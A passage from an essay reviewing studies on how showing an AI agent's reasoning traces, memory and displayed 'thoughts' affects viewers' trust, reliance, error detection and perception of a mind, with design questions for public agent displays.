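| Agreed with the AI, without the third score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
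| Agreed with the AI, with the third score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from having the third score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

With the third score, both groups that read reasoning agreed with the AI significantly more often than the group that did not (p < 0.001). The increase was about four percentage points, or less than one extra decision in 20. Chen, Gao and Liang call this trust, but they measured reliance. The longer reasoning had no more effect on agreement than the shorter version.

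Everyone became more accurate with the third score, but people who read the AI's reasoning gained less from it. The researchers conclude that the reasoning made participants rely less on what they knew. In the garden, the secretary might know that the school has cancelled its Saturday booking when the agent does not. A fluent paragraph from the agent about the clash could make her slightly less likely to act on this.

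The smaller gain may also be due to a higher starting accuracy. Chen, Gao and Liang report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy when participants had the same information as the AI, because agreeing with the AI was then usually the better choice. The groups that read reasoning therefore started higher, so their gain would be smaller even if their final decisions were just as good.

For the extensive version, a model rewrote Gemini's reasoning as three first-person reasons supporting the decision, worded as though the AI were working the problem out on the spot. Participants did not see the raw trace. Raw traces often contain doubts and changes of direction that might have warned them, so the experiment is better evidence about polished summaries than about full traces. Participants also got no feedback on their decisions, so they could not learn when the AI was wrong.

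### Which answers did people accept?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) counted right and wrong answers separately. They showed 125 high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could not solve the questions. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

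The study had five groups of 25. One saw only the question and the answer. Each of the other four also saw one addition, which was the raw reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. Other models wrote the summary and the arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered.

Their results allow a simple calculation of how well calibrated each group was. It takes two numbers, because people can be bad at telling right from wrong, too accepting overall, or both:

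**Discrimination = % of right answers accepted − % of wrong answers accepted**

**Excess acceptance = % of all answers accepted − % of all answers that were right**

A perfect judge would score 100 on discrimination and 0 on excess acceptance. Someone who accepted every answer in this experiment would score 0 and 50. People who read the raw trace accepted 75% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones, so their discrimination was 75 − 54 = 21 points. Since half the answers were right, they accepted (75 + 54) ÷ 2 = 64.5% overall, and their excess acceptance was 64.5 − 50 = 14.5 points.

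| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Excess acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 14.5 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 7.3 |

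People who saw the raw trace and people who saw two-sided arguments both correctly judged whether an answer was right 60.4% of the time, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. The trace led people to accept more right answers and had almost no effect on how many wrong ones they accepted. The two-sided arguments led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so they were no more accepting overall than people who saw only the answer. The one-sided argument led people to accept more of both right and wrong answers.

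By these figures, the raw trace improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones about as much as the two-sided arguments did. Of the answers people accepted, 41.9% were wrong with the trace and 40.9% with the two-sided arguments, compared with 47.3% for the answer alone. This does not fit well with the paper's abstract, which presents the two-sided arguments as the only format that genuinely improved this ability.

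Which format is better also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose the rate at which people accept right answers and the rate at which they accept wrong ones both stayed the same. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people who read the trace would judge about 72% of its answers correctly, compared with 66% for people who read both sides. If it were right 20% of the time, the figures would be about 52% and 56%.

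However, each group made only about 200 judgements, so a 6.6-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. None of the formats made people good at judging answers they could not check, and even the best groups were only about ten points more accurate than random guessing.

### The errors that readers miss

A conclusion can look acceptable even when the reasoning behind it is flawed. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice such flaws. They showed each of 800 online workers a picture and description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and a step-by-step explanation. Some explanations were sound. In the others, the researchers had left out a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated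 their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system to make similar judgements.

| Explanation | Said that it contained an error | Average trust, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers missed about 61% of the omissions, compared with about a third of the contradictions and invented details. Those who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.12, almost as high as the 3.23 from people who had read a sound explanation. Those who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99.

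These rates may be higher than an operator could expect from casual viewers, because the researchers asked every participant whether there was an error. Some participants may have noticed a missing step but thought it too obvious to state. Moral questions are also an unusual test, since people may disagree with a verdict without finding fault in the reasoning.

The result for omissions still matters for public displays because reasoning traces often leave things out. Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common error in untampered explanations from six models. Their participants could compare the explanation with the picture and description, but a viewer of the garden's page may have nothing to compare with a trace that never mentions Dilys's operation.

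The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations, using hedged words such as "might" and "perhaps", confident words such as "definitely" and "obvious", or neutral wording. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Tone made no significant difference to their trust or agreement. A display with a confident tone could therefore make viewers less careful without changing their scores on a trust questionnaire.

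Those percentages probably include the sound explanations, because they average about 46%, whereas readers found around 58% of the planted errors. Some of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. But Park and colleagues report that the effect of tone was clearest for omissions, so confident wording probably led readers to miss some real errors.

Readers can do much better when the task is easy to check. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted wrong calculations and false premises in explanations of arithmetic, logic and reading problems. Fifty people recruited from university classes looked for the errors in explanations presented in six formats. With plain step-by-step text, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of sound explanations.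 With a format that stated a plan before carrying it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%.

Even so, slightly more people preferred the planned format overall (13, compared with 11 for the plain text). Readers in the ReTrace experiment also preferred reorganised traces but didn't judge the answers any more accurately. Lim and colleagues' percentages are rough because each participant saw each format only once in this task. That left around 25 judgements of sound explanations and 25 of faulty ones per format. But the gap in finding errors is large, which is a reason not to choose a layout by asking people which one they like.

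### Lower trust without less reliance

Some displays make people more sceptical. PaperTrail is an interface for researchers who use a language model to answer questions about scientific papers. It splits the model's answer into separate claims, matches them with claims and evidence in the papers, and marks any of the model's claims without support. It also lists relevant claims that the answer left out, the kind of error that readers in Park and colleagues' study were worst at noticing.

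*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) compared it with an ordinary interface that linked sentences to passages in the sources. Twenty-six NASA researchers used both. Each time, they started from a draft of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They could question the model, check the evidence and edit the draft until they were satisfied.

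The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

**Reliance = 1 − (word edits ÷ number of words in the longer version)**

An edit is a word that the participant added, removed or replaced. Very common words such as "the" don't count. If someone replaced 40 of the 150 counted words in a draft, their reliance would be 1 − 40 ÷ 150, or about 0.73.

| | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
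|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance, 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the finished text, 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Participants said afterwards that they trusted the model significantly less with PaperTrail than with ordinary source links (p = 0.015). Their reliance on it did not change significantly, and they kept about as much of its text either way. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a crowded new interface left people with less time and attention for editing. The interface took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. The researchers also suggest that some people trusted the model more after checking its claims while others trusted it less, so the effects on editing cancelled out.

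The reliance score treats keeping a false claim the same as keeping a true one, so the study cannot show whether people relied on the right parts of the draft or whether their lower trust was also better calibrated. The sample was also small, and the researchers had dropped 12 of the 38 people who finished, some for rushing or typing gibberish and others because delays had kept them from using the system properly.

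Both PaperTrail and the two-sided arguments from Palod and colleagues gave readers specific reasons to doubt the answer, which may explain why neither made people more accepting. The reasoning in the hiring experiment, like Palod and colleagues' one-sided argument, gave readers only reasons to agree.

### Why reasoning persuades people

One explanation is that people value work they can see, an effect researchers call the labor illusion. In 2011, Buell and Norton reported experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. Some users watched a display of the work while they waited, such as a list of the airlines being searched. They valued the service more than users who got identical results immediately. According to *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), people valued the service more when they were shown the search, regardless of how much searching was done.

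Chen, Zhu and Zheng found a similar effect in ordinary use of AI. They studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. When a model had already answered the same opening question, the site randomly either showed the stored answer all at once or had the model write a new one, which appeared word by word.

The researchers found 265 texts that had been shown to visitors both gradually and all at once. Of the votes that picked a winner, these texts won 57% when the words appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters also called the instant version less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect, although the wording was identical.

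Visible effort may not be the whole reason, because text that appears gradually could also be easier to follow. The votes are consistent with either explanation. Waiting longer did not in itself help. Among answers that visitors watched appear, those that took longer than usual for their length won no more votes, and visitors who had waited longer were less likely to ask a second question.

The same effect could have contributed to the hiring experiment's result. Participants who saw reasoning watched it appear at 20 words per second, while the others watched a spinning icon. Some of the extra agreement may have come from the animation rather than the reasons. A public page that adds an agent's thoughts line by line would have the same advantage over a page that publishes the finished record with the same text.

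Reasoning traces also look like the work of someone who knows the subject. Palod and colleagues suspect that readers see familiar problem-solving language and conclude that the answer must be sound. When participants found a raw trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time but judged only 55.8% of those answers correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged 66.7% of those answers correctly. Finding a trace helpful was therefore poor evidence that the answer was right. This doesn't prove that feeling helped made people less careful, since a muddled trace may be a real sign that the answer is wrong.

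Ease of reading may also affect trust. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), a small group of biologists rated how different materials affected their trust in an AI agent. The agent's plain-language explanations got the highest average rating (3.90), ahead of its code (3.62) and checks by an AI reviewer (3.11). The comparison is loose because not everyone rated all three. Still, the explanations are the easiest of the three to read, while the code is a more direct record of the analysis. One biologist wanted live logs "to get a feeling something is actually happening", but a log can give that feeling even if the analysis is wrong.

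Finally, the same system usually produces both the answer and the explanation. As Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out, calibrated trust requires accurate information about how a system performs, but an agent's account of its own work is another output of that system. If the garden's agent misreads the calendar, its trace will probably contain a clear and sensible argument based on the misreading.

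### People who only watch

Outside viewers differ from these participants in ways that could make them either more or less trusting. They usually lack the private knowledge that participants had in the hiring experiment, so the agent's reasoning can't displace it. They are more like Palod and colleagues' participants when they said they did not know how to solve a problem. In those cases, participants judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the raw trace and 46.7% with only the answer. This comparison uses only part of an already small sample, but it suggests that a trace may help people who have little other information.

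Viewers also have less reason to be careful than participants in the hiring and exam experiments, who were paid for accurate judgements. Viewers are not, and mistakes have no consequences for them. Visitors to compar:IA voted under similar conditions, although they had asked the questions themselves, and the way the text appeared strongly affected their choices.

People who work with agents often base their trust on things that a public page does not provide. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, some interviewees trusted an agent despite gaps in what they could see, because they had experience with it or other safeguards were in place. One said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". A visitor to a public page has no such experience and no control over the safeguards, so they may give the visible reasoning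 more weight.

However, viewers who keep watching may get the feedback that participants in the hiring experiment never had. Someone watching a model play Pokémon might read in its reasoning that there is a door ahead, then see the character walk into a wall. If this happens several times in an hour, the viewer has good evidence that the model navigates badly. That should help viewers calibrate their trust, but only where the display shows results they can recognise as mistakes.

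There seems to be no controlled study of whether visible reasoning makes outside viewers' trust better or worse calibrated. Experiments with chatbot users, such as *Watching AI Think* (2026), have found that visible "thinking" changes ratings of trust, but those participants were talking to the system about their own problems. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025) does study an audience, looking at how fans of the AI entertainer Neuro-sama discover and bond with her, and it describes research on such performers as sparse.

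The closest study design is in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026). Participants read simulated logs of an agent's week of work on tasks such as grocery shopping and scheduling deliveries, and rate their trust after days 2, 4 and 7. They do not set the tasks and cannot intervene, although the researchers ask them to take the user's point of view. The agent follows the user's wishes about when to ask permission in some logs but not in others. It completes every task correctly, however, so the study cannot test whether readers trust good work more than bad. A version for outside viewers would need some weeks in which the agent makes mistakes, and a comparison between people who see only the log and people who also see the agent's reasoning.

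## Does visible thinking make a system seem to have a mind?

Showing viewers an agent's thoughts may affect whether they think it has a mind, as well as how much they trust it. People who saw the Bath robot's program were somewhat more likely to say that the robot was thinking, though that result was fragile. Chatbot studies provide more evidence, because several teams have shown people the same chatbot with and without visible "thoughts".

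Most of these experiments measured whether people found the system empathetic, warm or humanlike, not whether they thought it had goals (perceived agency) or could feel anything (perceived sentience). Someone can find a sympathy card warm without believing that the card has feelings, so a higher score on such a scale does not establish that people saw a mind.

### A chatbot that displayed its good intentions

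In *Watching AI Think*, 234 American adults each told a chatbot about two personal problems, a habit they wanted to change and a recent situation that had upset them. The chatbot replied to each problem with one short suggestion. Of the participants, 77 saw only the suggestions, while the others first saw a "thinking" pane for five seconds. The pane expressed emotional support for 77 of them, such as an aim to give the user a "safe and supportive environment", and expertise for the other 80, such as an aim to rely on evidence-based strategies.

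The software produced the displayed thinking by separately asking GPT-4o for a sentence or two about the chatbot's values and intentions, not for reasoning about the person's problem. It requested the suggestion with the same prompt in all three groups, so the displayed thinking did not affect the suggestion.

| Average rating | Emotional thoughts | Expert thoughts | No thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
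| Emotional responsiveness, 0 to 100 | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust, 0 to 100 | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Overall perceived empathy, 0 to 100 | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Warmth, 1 to 7 | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence, 1 to 7 | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
| Wish to talk to it again, 1 to 7 | 4.36 | 4.24 | 3.79 |

People who saw emotional thoughts rated the chatbot as significantly more emotionally responsive than either of the other groups did. They also rated it as warmer and more empathetic than people who saw no thoughts. Compared with no thoughts, expert thoughts significantly raised only ratings of understanding and trust. Ratings of competence did not differ significantly (p = 0.14), even though the expert thoughts were almost entirely about competence. The paper reports a p-value of 0.0033 for the overall empathy result, but the accompanying test statistic corresponds to about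 0.03, which is weaker evidence.

The pane also made people wait, and some of them liked that. One wrote that when the chatbot "paused to think, it made the conversation feel more real and human". Part of the advantage over the group that saw no thoughts may therefore come from the pause, or from the appearance of effort that made gradually written answers more popular on compar:IA. But people who saw emotional thoughts waited as long as people who saw expert thoughts, so the ten-point gap between them in emotional responsiveness must come from the words in those thoughts.

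Participants' comments differed in the same way. Several who saw emotional thoughts compared the chatbot to a friend, although others found it patronising or fake. Those who saw expert thoughts more often compared it to a search engine or a textbook. Both kinds of thoughts also raised expectations that the short suggestion did not meet. One person had expected a strategic, personal answer and complained that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome".

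The experiment mainly measured perceived empathy. Its scale includes statements such as "The chatbot expressed emotions" and "The chatbot showed interest in me", and a person could agree with the first because the pane contained emotional language. After both conversations, participants also answered questions about whether chatbots have feelings and intelligence, and the groups' answers did not differ significantly. The researchers used this comparison to confirm that the groups held similar beliefs, but because participants answered after using the chatbot, it is also the closest the study came to testing perceived sentience. Two short exchanges may have been too few to change a general belief about chatbots.

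### Six-word feelings and stated beliefs

Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer (2025), in *Using a Secondary Channel to Display the Internal Empathic Resonance*, tested thoughts that sound much more like feelings. They asked 188 people to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes about a difficult situation with another person. Before each reply, the model wrote a first-person "inner thought" of at most six words. The example in its instructions was "That makes me sad."

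The model wrote these thoughts for everyone, but only half of the participants saw them, in a separate field near where they typed. This is a better comparison than generating thoughts for only one group, because any influence of the thoughts on the replies was present in both groups. People who saw the thoughts gave the chatbot a median empathy score of 74.0 out of 100, compared with 64.5 among those who did not (p = 0.022). They did not write longer messages or talk for significantly longer. Schmidmaier and colleagues describe the effects as small, and they did not correct for testing several outcomes.

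The researchers also did not find out how participants interpreted the thoughts. A participant who read "That makes me feel frustrated" might have believed it, taken it as mere politeness, or hardly noticed it. The study measured perceived empathy, but not perceived agency or sentience.

Schmidmaier and colleagues recommend that designers present such thoughts as a design feature, not as evidence of consciousness, and avoid language that claims actual emotional states. Their own example, "That makes me sad", claims such a state. A display probably couldn't follow the recommendation and still produce sentences like that, so designers who follow it may have to accept lower empathy scores.

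Claims about belief are less dramatic than claims about feeling. *Chatbot Agents Displaying Non-factive Reasoning Enhance Expectation Confirmation* (Göldi and Rietsche, 2024) reports three studies with 280 people in total. "Non-factive" means that the text presents something as a belief, which could be false, rather than as knowledge. A brain icon marked these messages, which used wording such as "I believe that the user stated..." The displays significantly increased expectation confirmation, the sense that the system had behaved as expected.

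Göldi and Rietsche describe such displays as allowing a form of mindreading, in that users read the reasoning the agent has generated. But expectation confirmation doesn't measure whether people think the agent has a mind. On a public display, "I believe the polytunnel is free on Sunday" is more honest about uncertainty than "The polytunnel is free on Sunday", but it also attributes a belief to the agent.

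### Which text makes a system seem conscious?

Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI*, asked about experience more directly. They used 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model released in 2024. Three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features, including self-reflection, logical reasoning, empathy, emotion and knowledge. Then 123 South Korean adults read a short explanation of subjective consciousness and rated how conscious the AI seemed in each passage, also from 1 to 5. The participants knew that an AI had written the text.

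This comes close to measuring perceived sentience. To find out which features went with higher ratings, the researchers fitted a separate equation for each person:

**rating = constant + w₁ × self-reflection + w₂ × emotion + ... + w₈ × subjective expression**

Each weight, *w*, estimates how much a one-point increase in a feature changed that person's rating when the other features stayed the same. Suppose someone's weights were 0.4 for self-reflection and −0.3 for knowledge. A passage that scored 5 for self-reflection and 1 for knowledge would get a predicted rating 2.8 points higher than one with those two scores reversed, because 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.8.

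The eight features together predicted the ratings better than chance for 82 of the 123 people. Among those 82, self-reflection significantly raised the ratings given by 39 people, and the AI's expression of its own emotions raised those given by 35. An emphasis on knowledge lowered the ratings given by 39. Empathy, meaning recognition of someone else's feelings, was neutral overall.

These tendencies are common but not universal. Thirty-nine people is just under a third of the sample. Kang and colleagues sorted respondents into seven clusters with different patterns, and fluent language lowered the ratings in one cluster and raised them in another. Each person's equation was also based on only 99 ratings, so it could easily have missed weaker effects.

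A larger problem is that the researchers did not rewrite passages to change one feature at a time. A passage in which Claude described its emotions probably differed from a factual passage in many other ways, some of which nobody scored. The definitions of the features also overlap with the outcome. The researchers defined emotion partly as experiencing subjective feelings, and self-reflection as recognising oneself as a distinct entity and reflecting on internal states. A passage that scores highly on those definitions already reads like the work of something conscious, so respondents' agreement is not very surprising.

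Still, the distinction between empathy and emotion helps make sense of the chatbot experiments. The emotional thoughts in *Watching AI Think* were mostly about the user's feelings and the chatbot's intention to be supportive. They made the chatbot seem more empathetic without detectably changing whether people believed chatbots have feelings, as one would expect from Kang and colleagues' results. Some of the six-word thoughts, such as "That makes me feel frustrated", expressed the chatbot's own emotion. Those seem more likely to have raised perceived sentience, but participants weren't asked about it.

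People who knew more about language models, and people who used them more often, gave higher ratings of the overall likelihood that Claude 3 Opus was conscious. The correlations were moderate (0.34 and 0.31), and they could mean that people who find chatbots lifelike read more about them. Even so, operators should not assume that technical knowledge will keep viewers from seeing a mind in the system.

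### What a reasoning or memory pane contains

Much of an ordinary agent's reasoning is about its task. The trace in the garden case, for example, shows the agent comparing a school booking with a free afternoon and choosing a day. By Kang and colleagues' account, such text should do little to make the agent seem conscious, and a trace full of facts might make it seem less so.

Traces also contain sentences like "Wait, I misread the calendar". This describes a mistake in the work, whereas Kang and colleagues defined self-reflection in terms of awareness of oneself and one's internal states. "I notice that I keep making this mistake, and it troubles me" would fit their definition much better. It is not known whether viewers make this distinction, because Kang and colleagues' respondents read pieces of conversation, not working notes.

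Memory panes vary even more. A note that Dilys finds afternoons hard is knowledge about someone else, whereas a stored persona describes the agent to itself. Void publicly describes itself as a digital consciousness, which combines self-reflection with an outright claim of experience. Two panels headed "Memory" could therefore push perceived sentience in opposite directions.

A little evidence suggests that memory itself encourages people to see a mind in a system, if one accepts language models as stand-ins for people. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), language models played users with assigned personalities who talked to an AI assistant. With two of the user models, giving the assistant memory made the simulated users more likely to attribute a mind to it. Changing the assistant's style had no such effect. The attributions appeared early in the conversations. Nine of the thirteen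 user characteristics, including the need for relationships, also made the simulated users more likely to see a mind.

The study used simulation because researchers cannot randomly assign personalities to real people. But a model asked to play a lonely person may reproduce what people write about loneliness rather than what lonely people do. The study's measure also combines knowing, wanting, feeling and judging, so it mixes perceived agency with perceived sentience. At best, the study gives a reason to test memory panes on human viewers.

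### Ten answers instead of one

If a single confident answer makes a model seem like a person, showing how much its answers vary might make it seem more like a machine. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested this idea with 19 people, nearly all graduate students, in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*. ("Stochasticity" is the element of chance in how a model picks its words.) Each person considered one question, such as who invented the lightbulb or how a busy engineer should balance work and life. They saw one GPT-4 answer, ten answers to the same question, and ten answers with colours marking their similarities, in varying order.

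After each version, participants filled in questionnaires on trust and anthropomorphism, the latter covering how natural, lifelike and conscious the system seemed. Neither measure differed significantly between the versions. The study could have missed a real effect, because it had so few participants and most of them already had little tendency to see human traits in machines.

The interviews help explain why the display might not work as intended. One participant who saw contradictory answers to a logic puzzle called the output "word salad" and concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about. Another gave the answers the highest score for being lifelike because they were all different. A third pointed out that a person asked the same question ten times would also vary the wording. People can evidently take variation as a sign of either chance or spontaneity. An operator who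 published several runs of the same agent to make it look more mechanical might make it look less so to some viewers.

Swoopes and colleagues used a scale that includes "conscious" alongside "natural" and "lifelike", so a change in the total score could have come from perceived sentience or from better prose. The other studies have similar limitations.

| Study | What it asked about | Perceived agency | Perceived sentience |
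|---|---|---|---|
| *Watching AI Think* | Empathy, warmth and competence | Not measured | Only through a closing question about chatbots' feelings |
| Schmidmaier and colleagues | Empathy | Not measured | Not measured |
| Göldi and Rietsche | Whether the system behaved as expected | Not measured | Not measured |
| Kang and colleagues | Consciousness | Not measured | Measured fairly directly |
| *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* | Mind attribution, by simulated users | Mixed with sentience | Mixed with agency |
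| Swoopes and colleagues | Anthropomorphism and trust | Not measured separately | One item within a wider scale |

The empty column is a serious gap in the evidence on public displays. An agent's page shows its plans, decisions and actions, which one would expect to raise its perceived agency. Perceived sentience might then rise too, since people in Pauketat and colleagues' survey experiment who read that a fictional assistant was autonomous also rated it as more sentient. No study here shows whether this happens when people watch a real agent at work.

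High scores also may not reflect sincere beliefs. Friend and Goffin, in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, discuss the proposal that people treat empathetic chatbots like fictional characters, by joining in a game of make-believe. A viewer of AI Village who writes that an agent is "sulking" may only be speaking the way people do when they say Hamlet is sad. A questionnaire that measures only how sad the agent seemed would not distinguish make-believe from sincere belief. Critics of empathetic AI would still worry, because people can grow attached to something they know is pretending.

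### From seeming to reason to being believed

Perceived mind would matter for trust if people deferred to systems because they seemed to think. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, make an argument of this kind. They present no new experiment, so the case depends on how well each step holds up against other people's evidence:

1. Displayed reasoning looks like a person thinking. It comes in ordered steps, often in the first person, and it sometimes revises an earlier assumption.
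2. This resemblance encourages people to describe the system as understanding and reasoning.
3. Once people see it as something that reasons, it becomes the sort of thing to which they could leave a judgement.
4. If they also believe that it knows more or reasons better than they do, they let its conclusion replace their own weighing of the evidence.

Lack and colleagues argue that perceived authority drives deference, and they call anthropomorphism "a vehicle, not a driver of deference". They note that people are thinking beings too, yet nobody trusts just anyone to work out a drug dose. They add that people who see a general mind in a system may assume that, because it does one task well, it can do related tasks too.

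The evidence for the second step is mixed. In *Watching AI Think*, people compared the chatbot to a friend when it showed emotional thoughts, and to textbooks and search engines when it showed expert thoughts. The expert thoughts raised understanding and trust by almost ten points, so people apparently trusted the chatbot more without seeing it as more of a person. This fits the idea that authority increases trust, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that visible thinking increases trust through anthropomorphism.

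The third step has a similar weakness, because people rely heavily on machines that nobody believes can think. The crew of the Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system until the ship ran aground, although the system displayed no reasoning. Lack and colleagues try to set such cases aside by arguing that people do not usually treat calculators and clocks as authorities, but they later write that many people do grant a calculator this kind of authority. If so, seeing a mind in a machine is at most one reason people defer to it.

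The fourth step has the most support. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which some clinicians, shown AI explanations that contradicted known medical facts, responded that "the model must know something I don't". They also cite experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which explanations led lay people to over-rely on the AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. Lay people have more reason to think the AI knows better than they do. These studies used several kinds of explanation, including visual ones, so they are only indirect evidence about reasoning traces. The hiring experiment displayed reasoning and found slightly more agreement, but it did not measure whether participants thought the AI had a mind.

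Explanations can also make people defer less to a chatbot. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes a study in which people gave a chatbot's advice less weight when its explanation suggested that the advice might be poor. So a display that reveals weak evidence can make people more cautious, even when the chatbot explains itself fluently.

The argument depends much more on people believing that a system can reason and judge (perceived agency) than on their believing that it can feel (perceived sentience). Most people believe that a dog can feel pain, but they don't rely on its judgment. Kang and colleagues' findings about emotion and self-reflection therefore do little to support the argument, and a display could avoid all emotional language and still invite the deference that worries Lack and colleagues.

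This argument would not be difficult to test directly. The garden's operator could write the same explanation in two ways, "I remember that Dilys finds afternoons hard, so I think Sunday is better" and "Selected Sunday; stored note says afternoons are hard", and show each to a separate group of viewers. Half of each group would read that the agent had an excellent record, and the other half that it was new. Researchers would separately measure perceived agency, perceived sentience, and acceptance of right and wrong decisions. If the argument is correct, first-person wording will make people accept more wrong decisions mainly when the agent's record looks excellent, and perceived agency will account for the increase. If people accepted more wrong decisions without seeing more of a mind, fluency or visible effort would be a better explanation.

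Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should discourage people from asking models to give reasons for their outputs. That goes further than the evidence supports. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who saw raw traces accepted more right answers without accepting more wrong ones, and traces often mention influences that final answers omit. But one of Lack and colleagues' warnings would hold even if every trace were faithful, because a reader may still accept a wrong answer after seeing an accurate account of how the system reached it.

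### What designers owe viewers

Perceived sentience raises a different worry, that people may give a system too much or too little moral concern. Mustafa Suleyman took the firmest position in an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, written as chief executive of Microsoft AI. He saw no evidence that current systems are conscious, but thought developers could soon combine existing techniques to build systems that seem conscious. He expected many people to be convinced, to form unhealthy attachments, and to campaign for the systems' rights and welfare. He therefore argued that companies should not build AI that seems conscious or encourage people to think their AI is conscious.

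His argument does not depend on settling what consciousness is, because the harms he describes result from AI seeming conscious. Kang and colleagues similarly hold that most of the issues arise whether an AI is conscious or merely seems to be. His position clearly rules out some features of public displays. An operator who follows it would not instruct an agent to write "That makes me sad", and would not publish a self-description with a heading such as "The Soul".

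Memory, planning and autonomy are harder to judge. Suleyman lists them, along with claims of subjective experience, as ingredients of a seemingly conscious system. But an agent really does store notes, make plans and act without asking each time, and a transparency display exists to show people that. Hiding the memory and plans to make the agent look less like a mind would give viewers a less accurate picture of what it can do. Designers can avoid much of this conflict by separating agency from sentience. A display can show that an agent pursues a goal over several weeks without suggesting that failure would upset it. Viewers may still connect agency with sentience, as Pauketat and colleagues' participants strongly did.

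The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo proposed a more flexible rule in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025). They hold that an artificial system should prompt emotional reactions that fit its actual capacities and moral status, meaning how much its interests matter for their own sake. Designers can break the rule by making people care too much about a system that cannot be harmed, care too little about one that can, or have the wrong type of emotional reaction.

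For an agent with no capacity to feel, Schwitzgebel and Sebo's policy leads to much the same design as Suleyman's position. If a future system might be able to suffer, Suleyman would still have designers avoid the appearance of consciousness, whereas Schwitzgebel and Sebo would object to making that system seem as unfeeling as a spreadsheet. The weakness of their policy is that it requires designers to match a system's appearance to whether it can feel, which nobody knows how to establish. Schwitzgebel and Sebo acknowledge that experts and the public disagree about the facts and the values. An operator might state this disagreement on the page, though a sentence about uncertainty may do little to counter the impression left by hours of watching an agent that writes as if it has feelings.

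Removing every sign of a mind could also hide information that matters. Suppose the garden's agent writes in its trace, "I feel terrible about turning Dilys down", and then offers her a slot that belongs to another group. Each part of a model's output depends on the text before it, so that sentence may have contributed to the mistake whether or not the agent felt anything. If the operator filters out emotional language, viewers will see the strange offer but not the sentence that may have led to it. Researchers studying whether such systems have states that deserve moral concern would also lose part of the record, and they could not tell from the filtered page whether the model's output had expressed distress.

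Keeping the sentence does not mean accepting it as testimony. *The "humans are imperfect reporters too" defense* (2026) rejects a common defence of model self-reports, which holds that it is unfair to demand more of a machine than of people, who also describe their own thoughts imperfectly. The paper calls this bad logic because there is no solid reason to believe that similar processes produce the two kinds of report. When Dilys says that she feels terrible, her listeners have grounds for believing her besides her words, including that they are built much as she is, but they have no such grounds with the agent. The sentence in its trace is a record of what the model wrote, which researchers can compare with its behaviour or activations.

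This objection applies to removing text that the model produced in the course of its work, but not to removing signs of a mind that the designer added for effect, such as a brain icon, a deliberate pause, or an instruction to write six words of feeling before every reply. Removing those signs hides nothing about the agent because they were never evidence about it.

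## How much detail should a display give, and in what words?

The garden's agent produces nearly a dozen items when it answers one email, and the operator has to decide which of them a stranger sees first. The operator can organize the page by step, task or day, show original text or a summary, and publish live or afterwards. They must also choose what stays hidden until someone clicks, how to mark gaps, and whom to name as the author of each text. More detail gives viewers more to check, but their time is limited and the extra detail does not always help them.

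### An explanation that restored trust, until it grew

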